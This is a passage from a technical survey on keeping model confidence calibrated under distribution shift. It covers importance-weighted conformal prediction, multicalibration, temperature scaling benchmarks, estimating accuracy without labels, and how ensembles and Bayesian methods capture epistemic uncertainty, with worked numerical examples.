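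Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new population had some chance of appearing in the old one. If a group C first appears after deployment, then $p_0(x) = 0$ for its members, and no weighting of examples from groups A and B can reveal the model's accuracy on group C.

### Conformal prediction with and without weights

Instead of correcting a model's probabilities, conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a numerical outcome:

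1. Fit a model $\mu$ to one part of the labeled data.
2. Compute the error $|y_i - \mu(x_i)|$ for each of $n$ other labeled examples, called the calibration set.
3. Choose a coverage rate $1 - \alpha$, such as 90%, and let $q$ be the error that ranks $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ from the smallest, rounding the rank up.
4. For a new input $x$, output the interval from $\mu(x) - q$ to $\mu(x) + q$.

With 99 calibration examples and a rate of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so at most $q$. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives wide intervals. For a classifier, the error can be one minus the probability the model gives the true class. The prediction set then includes every class whose error would be at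 most $q$ if it were the true class.

Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving calibration example $i$ the weight

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new input $x$ has the remaining weight. Its true error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold $q$ is the smallest value for which errors no larger than $q$ have a total weight of at least $1 - \alpha$. The resulting intervals provably contain the true value at least $1 - \alpha$ of the time, provided that $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, the populations overlap and the density ratio is known up to a constant factor.

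Placing weight on an infinite error shows when there is too little relevant data. Suppose the calibration set has nine examples from group A and three from group B, with weights again 1/3 for A and 3 for B. A new input from group B gets 3/15, or 20%, of the total weight. The calibration errors account for only 80%, so an interval with 90% coverage has to be infinitely wide. The unweighted method would return a finite interval from the same 12 examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also illustrates the method with two groups whose frequencies change.

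Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils, each with five features. They created a shift by resampling the test data in favor of certain feature values, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
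| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between runs with weighting than without. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with a calibration set cut to the effective sample size, coverage varied almost exactly as much as in the weighted runs, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

The test favored reweighting because resampling left $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged by construction, and logistic regression, one of the two methods used to estimate the weights, had exactly the right form for the shift. The other method, a random forest, also reached 91.0% coverage, but some of its intervals were much longer. In about 2% of cases it gave a probability of 100% that an input was new, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%.

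Estimating a density ratio is harder with many features, but sometimes a simpler ratio is enough. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from genetic measurements when the mix of ancestries changes. If the measurements have the same distribution within each ancestry as before, and ancestry affects life expectancy only through them, the developer can weight by the ratio of ancestry frequencies instead of comparing two distributions over thousands of genetic features.

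The coverage guarantee is an average over new inputs, so intervals can contain the true value too often in one group and too rarely in another. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every individual input for every data distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the weighted method to produce whole predictive distributions, with the same reduction in effective sample size. The standard guarantee assumes that the new input distribution does not depend on the training data. This assumption may well fail if a model chooses its own next inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this case feedback covariate shift and describes a separate weighting for it. Other conformal methods update their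 thresholds as a stream of data changes.

### Multicalibration and universal adaptability

All these weights are specific to one new population. A developer who doesn't yet know where a model will be used could instead prepare for many populations with multicalibration, which requires the model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a weaker version, often called multiaccuracy, to protect estimates against shifts. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and predicted probability $\hat p(X)$, it requires

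$$\bigl|E_0[c(X)\,(Y - \hat p(X))]\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every function $c$ in a collection $\mathcal{C}$, where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. A function that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else tests whether predictions for that group are right on average. Other functions give different inputs different weights, as importance weighting does.

The connection to covariate shift follows from applying the importance-weighting identity to the prediction error:

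$$E_*[Y - \hat p(X)] = E_0[w(X)\,(Y - \hat p(X))].$$

If the density ratio $w$ is in $\mathcal{C}$, the right side is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, so the average prediction in the new population is almost correct. The developer doesn't need to know which function in $\mathcal{C}$ equals $w$. If none does, the bound grows with the distance from $w$ to the closest function in $\mathcal{C}$. Kim and colleagues call a model universally adaptable if its estimates for any new population are nearly as good as those from weights fitted to that population.

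To build such a model, their algorithm searches for a function in $\mathcal{C}$ that predicts the model's remaining errors, adjusts the predictions to remove that pattern, and repeats until it finds no large violation. For groups A and B, it would move the predictions toward 90% and 50%, which give the correct average at any mix of the two groups. But suppose half of group B's inputs are of a kind the model gets right 70% of the time, and the other half are of a kind it gets right 30% of the time. If $\mathcal{C}$ does not distinguish the two kinds, the model may still report 50% when inputs of the second kind make up most of the group.

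Kim and colleagues tested the approach by using labeled data from one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another. Average mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target survey, partly because people aged 75 or older made up 13.7% of the source and 6.8% of the target.

| Method | Error in estimated mortality (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average from the old survey | 10.10 |
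| Importance weighting | 2.37 |
| Random forest | 1.11 |
| Random forest after the multicalibration algorithm | 0.52 |
| Random forest trained on reweighted data | 0.35 |

Most of the improvement over the old survey's average came from using a predictive model at all. The multicalibrated forest, trained without any data from the new survey, did about as well as the reweighted one. Results for subgroups were mixed. Among people aged 18 to 24, multicalibration reduced the forest's error from 6.03 points to 1.76, but importance weighting had almost no error.

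A second experiment, on voter turnout, showed that the choice of $\mathcal{C}$ matters. Kim and colleagues generated shifts of increasing strength, some with logistic regression and some with a decision tree. A model corrected with decision trees had low error on the tree-based shifts but considerable error on the logistic ones. Importance weighting stayed nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely.

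These results concern the average outcome in a population. An estimate of that average can be correct even when individual scores don't match the observed outcome frequencies. *HappyMap* (2023) extends universal adaptability to prediction and uncertainty estimates on unseen populations, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) derives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over. These extensions still need a collection of functions that can represent the shift.

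### A calibration loss without density ratios

Dong and colleagues also turned their condition for preserving calibration into a training method that avoids density ratios, which are unstable when the populations differ greatly. They add a second output layer to a classifier and train it on the labeled data to estimate $p(y \mid x)$. They then group old and new inputs by the classifier's confidence. If the average estimate in a group differs between old and new inputs, a penalty pushes the classifier to change its scores. The two populations can still be quite different, as long as inputs with the same score have the same average chance of each outcome in both.

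In the hardest of their digit-recognition tests, they trained networks on handwritten digits and applied them to photographs of house numbers. For LeNet-5, a small network, their method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 61.9% to 21.5% without using labels from the photographs. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number, left the ECE at 61.3%. An earlier method based on distributionally robust learning had already achieved much of the gain, with an ECE of 23.7%. With labels from the photographs, a standard calibration loss reduced the ECE to 1.03%.

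The method replaces the density ratio with $p(y \mid x)$, which is also hard to estimate. The second output layer learns $p(y \mid x)$ from the old data, so its estimates may be poor on new inputs that look very different. That could explain part of the remaining error. Dong and colleagues also assume that the true $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, an assumption shared by other methods of this kind.

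### Why unlabeled data cannot confirm covariate shift

Unlabeled inputs can show that $p(x)$ has changed and that the two populations lack overlap. To check that $p(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same, a developer needs labeled data from both populations, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out.

Unlabeled data can contradict some other assumptions, such as label shift. In the scanner example, a bright spot appears in 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. Under label shift, the share of images with a spot must therefore lie between 10% and 80%, so a share of 90% would rule label shift out. Covariate shift allows any share, so no set of unlabeled images could rule it out.

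Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the data fit both assumptions, but the two imply different error rates for every classifier. A method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption must therefore get it wrong under the other.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, quantify the difficulty with an example. Suppose every new input is identical, and the true chance of a correct answer is 25% in one scenario and 75% in another. The unlabeled data are the same in both scenarios, so any procedure must report the same probability in both and will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

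A correction based on a false assumption can make calibration worse. Suppose the mix of groups A and B changes to 25/75, but the classifier's accuracy on group B also rises from 50% to 80%. Its overall accuracy is then 82.5%, close to the original confidence of 80%, but importance weighting lowers that confidence to 60%.

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares its assumptions about shifts to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal studies. Researchers cannot verify that assumption from their data either, so they defend it with knowledge of how the data arose. A developer can defend the assumption of covariate shift in the same way, for example by showing that a clinic has changed only which patients it invites for a scan. A few new labels provide more direct evidence.

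### Recalibrating language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab compared reweighting against using a small number of new labels in an audit of language-model judges, models that grade other models' answers. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks from eight domains including mathematics, programming and summarization. They fitted corrections for these probabilities in one domain and tested them in another. One correction was Platt scaling, which passes a score through a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters.

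They first tested importance weighting on artificial shifts that satisfied its assumptions. In a case designed so that weighting should help, it reduced the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same score as the true weights gave. When they changed only $p(y \mid x)$, weighting made no difference, as expected from theory.

Reweighting made no difference between the real domains either, where the average Brier score was 0.362 with and without weights. A classifier could tell the questions of one domain from those of another almost perfectly by their words, so the domains hardly overlapped. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, because effective sample size measures only how unequal the weights are. Weights can be nearly equal because the populations match, or because all the old examples are about equally unlike the new ones, and capping the largest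 weights makes them more equal still. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the populations are also hard to tell apart.

Afrin and Shihab show that comparing how often answers are correct in the two domains can miss a complete failure of calibration. Suppose a calibrated judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. In a new domain, the first half could be correct 75% of the time and the second half 25%. Half the answers would still be correct overall, but every stated probability would be wrong by 50 percentage points. In the audit, the gap in accuracy was only weakly related to how well Platt scaling transferred, with a correlation of 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another.

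Labels from the new domain were more useful. For the eight main judges, the researchers counted how often a correction left the Brier score worse than with no correction:

| Correction | Fitted in the old domain | Fitted to 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

New labels helped both methods, but the simpler method transferred much better without them. These rates are uncertain because each domain had only 40 answers and the eight judges were small models (at most 7 billion parameters). The pattern was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the audit. Platt scaling from other domains worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

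## Measured calibration under shift, and predicting the loss without labels

A developer who has no labels from a new setting can still calibrate a model once, on held-out familiar data, and keep that correction after release. Experiments since 2019 have measured how well such corrections work when the data change. Other researchers have tried to use unlabeled inputs to predict the decline.

### Temperature scaling

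A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$:

$$\hat p_k = \text{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With $T = 1$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With $T = 2$, they give 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimizes the log loss on held-out labeled data. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that adjusting this single number was enough to calibrate modern networks well on data like their training data.

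The fitted $T$ reflects how overconfident the model was on the held-out data. Suppose a two-class model gives 95% confidence to a set of clear-weather images and is right about 90% of them. A $T$ of 1.34 lowers the confidence to 90%. If the model computes the same logits in fog but is right only 60% of the time, the scaled confidence is still 90%, which is 30 points too high. A $T$ of 7.26 would correct the confidence in fog but make it 30 points too low in clear weather.

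Temperature scaling can still give lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs if the network outputs logits that are closer together. The network has to produce that change, because $T$ only rescales the logits.

### Corrupted images, text and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 categories, and on ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 categories. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

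They compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including an ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of one network switched off. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 versions. A quarter of the versions fall below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile.

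| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. These quartiles combine all five corruption strengths, but the results for each strength fit the same pattern. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption grew stronger, and ensembles were best at large shifts.

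Doubling the number of filters in single networks did not improve calibration under medium and strong corruption, which suggests that an ensemble's advantage does not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of $k$ networks takes about $k$ times as much computation and storage as a single network, but five networks were enough for most of the gain.

Ovadia and colleagues class these corruptions as covariate shift because blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label. That description fits mild corruption best. Heavy blur erases details that identify the animal, so even an ideal classifier would have to be less certain.

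Text classifiers trained on posts from 10 online newsgroups were then tested on posts from 10 others. None of the available answers was right for the new posts, so the test measured whether the models became less certain. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain on the new posts, and temperature scaling made little difference.

Temperature scaling worsened calibration on advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks. The researchers simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% with no correction. Ensembles were no better calibrated than the uncorrected model, with a median ECE of 10.0%, but they had the best median Brier score. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 8.5%, and a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the values were random.

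Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria were tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### Shifts between hospitals, scanners and places

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. They tested models on mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, wildlife photographs from new locations, and sketches and paintings of objects the models had learned from photographs.

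Ensembles again improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Fine-tuning a foundation model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, also improved calibration on both compared with training from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. A comparison between networks of the same size showed that the earlier training explained the improvement. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

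For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few unrelated images to the calibration set. The researchers used photographs of textures, about 10% as many as the familiar images, labeled each one as equally likely to belong to every class, and fitted $T$ as usual. This made temperature scaling at least as good as a more complex method designed for shifts. It helped with medical scans as well as ordinary photographs, even though the textures look much less like scans than like ordinary photographs.

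The fog example shows how this can work. Suppose the added textures also receive 95% confidence before scaling. The best single confidence for the combined set is then

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.50}{1.1} = 86.4\%,$$

which requires a $T$ of about 1.6. Overconfidence in fog falls from 30 points to 26, but the model becomes 4 points underconfident in clear weather.

Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off between familiar and shifted data on five of the eight tasks: two object recognition tasks and the tasks on retinal images, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Corrections fitted with textures had much lower calibration error after the shift, but sometimes substantially higher error on familiar data. Lowering confidence on every input helps calibration when a shift reduces accuracy, but would make it worse in a case like Derner's, where the robot instructions in the new settings were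 easier.

Textures often harmed ensembles, which were already better calibrated under shift. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network and then averaging their predictions worked best. Averaging first and scaling afterwards gave better calibration on familiar data for most tasks, but worse after the shift. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each member scaled separately, gave the best results overall.

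Developers can also change how they train the model. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which replaces each training label with a slightly less certain one, with a penalty on confident predictions. Without any later correction, this combination gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved the ECE of standard training on two of them. Once the researchers applied a correction such as temperature scaling, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

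Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that much of the overconfidence arises late in training. For one network trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest after about 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method saves the early model and penalizes the final one for departing from the early model's probabilities. They also tested it on the language model Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on a set of science questions. The method reduced ECE on a set of commonsense questions from 25.4% to 12.5%, still well above the 1.7% it reached on the familiar science questions.

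### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling failed most in these studies on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 fixed encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They fitted $T$ on 400 clear images for each of four datasets and then added simulated cloud at five strengths.

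At the third strength, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average ECE rose from 0.034 on clear images to 0.400 under cloud, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. For seven encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.038 to 0.241, and scaling raised it to 0.251.

Individual encoders changed more than these averages, in both directions. At the same cloud strength, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Swin-Tiny's ECE likely rose because the model was underconfident on clear images. The fitted $T$ would then be below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including the cloudy ones.

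At the third cloud strength, ensembles lowered one encoder's ECE by 0.093 but slightly raised that of several others. The five members of each ensemble shared an encoder and differed only in the final classifier, so they probably had less room to disagree than the separately trained networks in the 2019 experiments. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

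Foundation models pretrained on images closer to the task were not better calibrated under corruption. Under all three kinds of corruption in the study, and at every strength, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The encoders also differed in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

A developer also could not have chosen the best encoder from its calibration on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE before and after adding cloud, then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 at the third cloud strength. Ranking the encoders by their accuracy on clear images did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.27.

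### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A developer might learn more from the new inputs than from calibration on familiar data. The simplest estimate of accuracy on unlabeled inputs is the model's average confidence. This estimate is correct only if overconfident and underconfident predictions balance out, which the developer cannot assume after a shift.

Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, does not require the model to be calibrated. The developer uses labeled familiar data to find a confidence threshold where the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% and 90% of predictions have confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If only 70% of predictions on new inputs are above 0.62, the estimated accuracy on those inputs is 70%. Individual predictions above the threshold may still be wrong, because the method matches only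 the share of predictions above it to the overall accuracy.

It assumes that the share of inputs above the threshold still equals accuracy after the shift, which can fail even under pure covariate shift. In the earlier example with groups A and B, accuracy fell from 80% to 60% when group A's share of the inputs fell from three quarters to one quarter. If all of group A but only 20% of group B is above the threshold, the share above it also starts at 80% but falls to 40%. The estimate would be right for every mix only if the share above the threshold matched the accuracy within each group, 90% for A and 50% for B.

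Confident errors are more dangerous because they can make the method overestimate accuracy. If the model gives every foggy image 95% confidence, all of them are above a threshold of 0.62, so the method estimates 100% accuracy even if the true accuracy is 60%.

Another method, difference of confidences, learns how much accuracy falls when average confidence falls. The developer builds many labeled practice sets, measures both drops on each and fits a regression. The regression corrects for a model whose confidence falls too little, as long as the relationship is the same in the practice sets and the real shift.

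### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Unsupervised risk estimation, which Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed in 2016, infers the error rate from the pattern of agreement between three parts of an input, such as readings from three sensors. It assumes that the parts are independent of one another once the true label is known.

A simple two-class version shows the idea. Let three predictors, one for each sensor, have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, each the same for both classes. Two predictors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

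$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \quad \text{which gives} \quad 2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

With three predictors there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Solving for the first gives

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the developer must also assume that the predictors do better than chance. The full method extends to more classes and to losses such as the log loss. It does not require $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, so it can work where methods for covariate shift fail.

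This method requires the sensors' errors to remain independent given the label. Suppose fog makes all three predictors give the same wrong answer on 20% of inputs and leaves the others unaffected. The first predictor's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, but the predictors agree more often, so the formula estimates its accuracy at 91%. Fog could plausibly affect all the sensors at once in this way.

### Why each method needs an assumption

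Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that for two-class problems, a perfect solution to calibration, quantification or accuracy prediction would also solve the other two. Quantification means estimating how common each class is in an unlabeled set.

Suppose a classifier marks 300 of 1,000 new scans as diseased. If perfectly calibrated probabilities of disease average 70% among those 300 and 10% among the other 700, then 210 of the first group and 630 of the second are correctly classified, so accuracy is 84%. The first group contains 210 diseased scans and the second contains 70, so the prevalence of disease is 28%. Conversely, a perfect quantifier, a method that estimates prevalence, could recover the calibrated probability for any score by finding the prevalence among all scans with that score.

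This last step requires the quantifier to be right for every group of scans with the same score, so knowing the overall prevalence, perhaps from a health survey, is not enough.

Garg and colleagues proved a limit on predicting accuracy from unlabeled inputs, and by Moreo's equivalence, that limit also applies to quantification and to calibration without new labels. Converting one problem into another may give a more convenient method, but it cannot remove the need for an assumption.

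Moreo also tested how much the choice of assumption matters. He simulated covariate shift by training classifiers on reviews from one website and testing them on sets with a growing share of reviews from another. He simulated label shift by varying the proportion of positive cases in 10 tabular datasets.

In the quantification tests, the rankings under covariate shift were nearly the reverse of those under label shift. An adaptation of TransCal, a calibration method that uses importance weights, ranked first under covariate shift and last of 13 methods under label shift. Standard quantification methods, which assume label shift, led in that setting, but under covariate shift they usually did worse than simply counting the classifier's predictions. Difference of confidences was an exception, ranking fairly high in both settings.

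The calibration tests gave less support to specialized methods. Under covariate shift, none of the four existing calibration methods designed for shifts beat ordinary Platt scaling overall, although three did better where Platt scaling was weakest, on models trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews. Two methods that Moreo adapted from the neighboring problems, one of them using difference of confidences, had significantly lower error than the others. Under label shift, the best methods estimated the new class frequencies and adjusted the probabilities to match. An adaptation of average thresholded confidence ranked 15th of 16.

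A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred can label a random sample of the new inputs. If accuracy is about 80%, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate it to within about 8 points, with 95% confidence. That is too imprecise to detect a small drop in accuracy, but a fall like the one under cloud, from 84% to 34%, would be obvious from a few dozen labels. Measuring ECE takes more labels, because each confidence bin needs enough examples to estimate its accuracy.

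## Epistemic uncertainty: whether a model's doubt grows away from its training data

Ideally, a model would become less certain on unfamiliar inputs without needing new labels. Ensembles did this better than single networks in most of the tests above, because their members often disagree about inputs unlike the training data. Their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, would remain no matter how much data the model had.

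### Two coins with the same odds

Suppose a gambler has two coins. The gambler knows that one is fair and that the other always lands the same way up, but doesn't know which way. For either coin, the gambler should forecast a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic and would disappear after a single toss.

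A forecast for one toss, called a marginal prediction, cannot distinguish the coins. A joint prediction, which covers several tosses together, can. Ten heads in a row have a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024, with the fair coin and 1/2 with the trick coin. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, use a similar pair of coins and compare two tosses:

| Two tosses | Fair coin | Trick coin |
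|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% |

The joint prediction also determines how one outcome should change the next forecast. After one head, the chance of another is 25/(25 + 25) = 50% for the fair coin and 50/(50 + 0) = 100% for the trick coin.

### Why an agent that gathers information needs joint predictions

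Suppose the gambler earns a point for each head in 100 tosses and can switch coins at any time. Tossing only the fair coin earns 50 points on average, while starting with the trick coin can earn an average of 74.75. If the trick coin lands heads, the gambler keeps it and earns 100 points. If it lands tails, the gambler switches and earns an average of 49.5 points from the other 99 tosses. An agent that has only marginal predictions can't tell the two coins apart, so it has no reason to try the trick coin first.

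*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) extends the example to $K$ actions, one of which behaves like the trick coin. An agent with correct joint predictions can try that informative action first, whereas an agent with only marginal predictions, even perfect ones, can do no better than choose at random, so the time it needs to find the action grows in proportion to $K$.

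Joint predictions also matter when an agent makes several choices at once. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type is almost certain to enjoy film A and dislike film B, and the other type has the opposite tastes. Films C and D each have a 62% chance of pleasing a user of unknown type, compared with 50% for A and B, so marginal predictions favor C and D. But the user has a 13.5% chance of enjoying neither C nor D, and will almost certainly enjoy one of A and B.

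Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good exploration when each action either succeeds or fails. They use a version of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses actions according to randomly drawn beliefs:

1. Use the joint predictive distribution to simulate $\tau$ outcomes for every action.
2. Draw a set of success rates that could plausibly have produced those outcomes.
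3. Take the action with the highest drawn rate, and update the model with the result.

An action with an uncertain payoff sometimes draws a high rate, so the agent tries it. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Over $T$ steps, the average regret per step is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the average error of the joint predictions. The first term shrinks as the agent gains experience. The other terms allow a constant loss at every step if the joint predictions are inaccurate or cover too few outcomes.

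An agent that updates its model one observation at a time needs this information even if only its next marginal prediction matters. If it stores only "50% heads", it cannot tell whether to keep the forecast at 50% or raise it to 100% after seeing heads.

### Doubt inside the wrong model family

Linear regression shows how epistemic uncertainty should behave. Suppose $y = \beta x$ plus random noise with variance 1, and a model estimates the slope $\beta$ from inputs whose squares sum to 100. With no prior preference among slopes, the variance of the estimated slope is 1/100. The predictive variance at a new input $x$ is therefore

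$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{x^2/100}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The standard deviation is about 1.0 at $x = 1$ and 2.2 at $x = 20$. With ten times as much data of the same kind, it falls to about 1.2 at $x = 20$. The model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data and shrinks as more data are added.

Now suppose that the true relationship is $\beta x + 0.05x^2$. If the training data consist of 50 inputs at −1 and 50 at 1, the quadratic term adds just 0.05 to each outcome. This is too small to detect, because noise alone typically moves the average of 100 outcomes by about 0.1. The term also leaves the estimated slope unchanged on average, because the inputs are symmetric about zero. At $x = 20$, however, it adds 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the model's prediction misses by about nine of its own standard deviations. More data at −1 and 1 would make the model more confident without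 correcting this error.

A model that included an $x^2$ term with an unknown coefficient would have a predictive variance of 1 + 4 + 1,600 at $x = 20$. That is a standard deviation of about 40, which easily covers the curve. The straight-line model's variance lacks the 1,600 term because the model treats only the slope as unknown. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) separates uncertainty about quantities within a model from uncertainty about whether its variables and model class are adequate, which it calls ontological uncertainty.

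Neural networks can fit complicated curves near their training data, but the functions they learn may become much simpler away from it. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that standard ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin, so they fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions. The networks in an ensemble can share this error.

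### Why ensemble members should disagree

Bayesian methods treat a network's weights $w$ as unknown. They start with a prior distribution over the weights, update it with the training data $D$ to get a posterior distribution, and average the predictions of all possible networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so practical methods average a limited number of predictions. The ensembles tested above, often called deep ensembles, are one example. Training pushes the member networks toward the same answers on familiar inputs but lets them differ elsewhere.

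Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The data determine $w_1$, but any value of $w_2$ fits equally well. Models with different values of $w_2$ therefore make the same predictions on the training data but different predictions when $x_2$ is not zero. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) builds on this idea with a method that varies a network's weights only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, to a first approximation. In tests on large models with limited memory, the method was better calibrated than several established ones.

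A common formula splits an ensemble's uncertainty using entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50/50 one. If $\hat p$ is the average of predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, then

$$H(\hat p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If two members both give heads a 50% chance, the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0, as with the fair coin. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit, as with the trick coin. If they give 90% and 10%, the average entropy is 0.47 bits and the disagreement is 0.53 bits.

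Ensemble members can also agree and be wrong, because they share their training data, architecture and training method. Straight lines fitted to different resamples of the regression data would typically differ by only a few units at $x = 20$, but they would all miss the true value by about 20. The ensembles tested on bacterial DNA probably shared errors too. Many of the predictions that reached 90% average confidence were wrong, and an ensemble can reach that level only if nearly all its members favor the same class.

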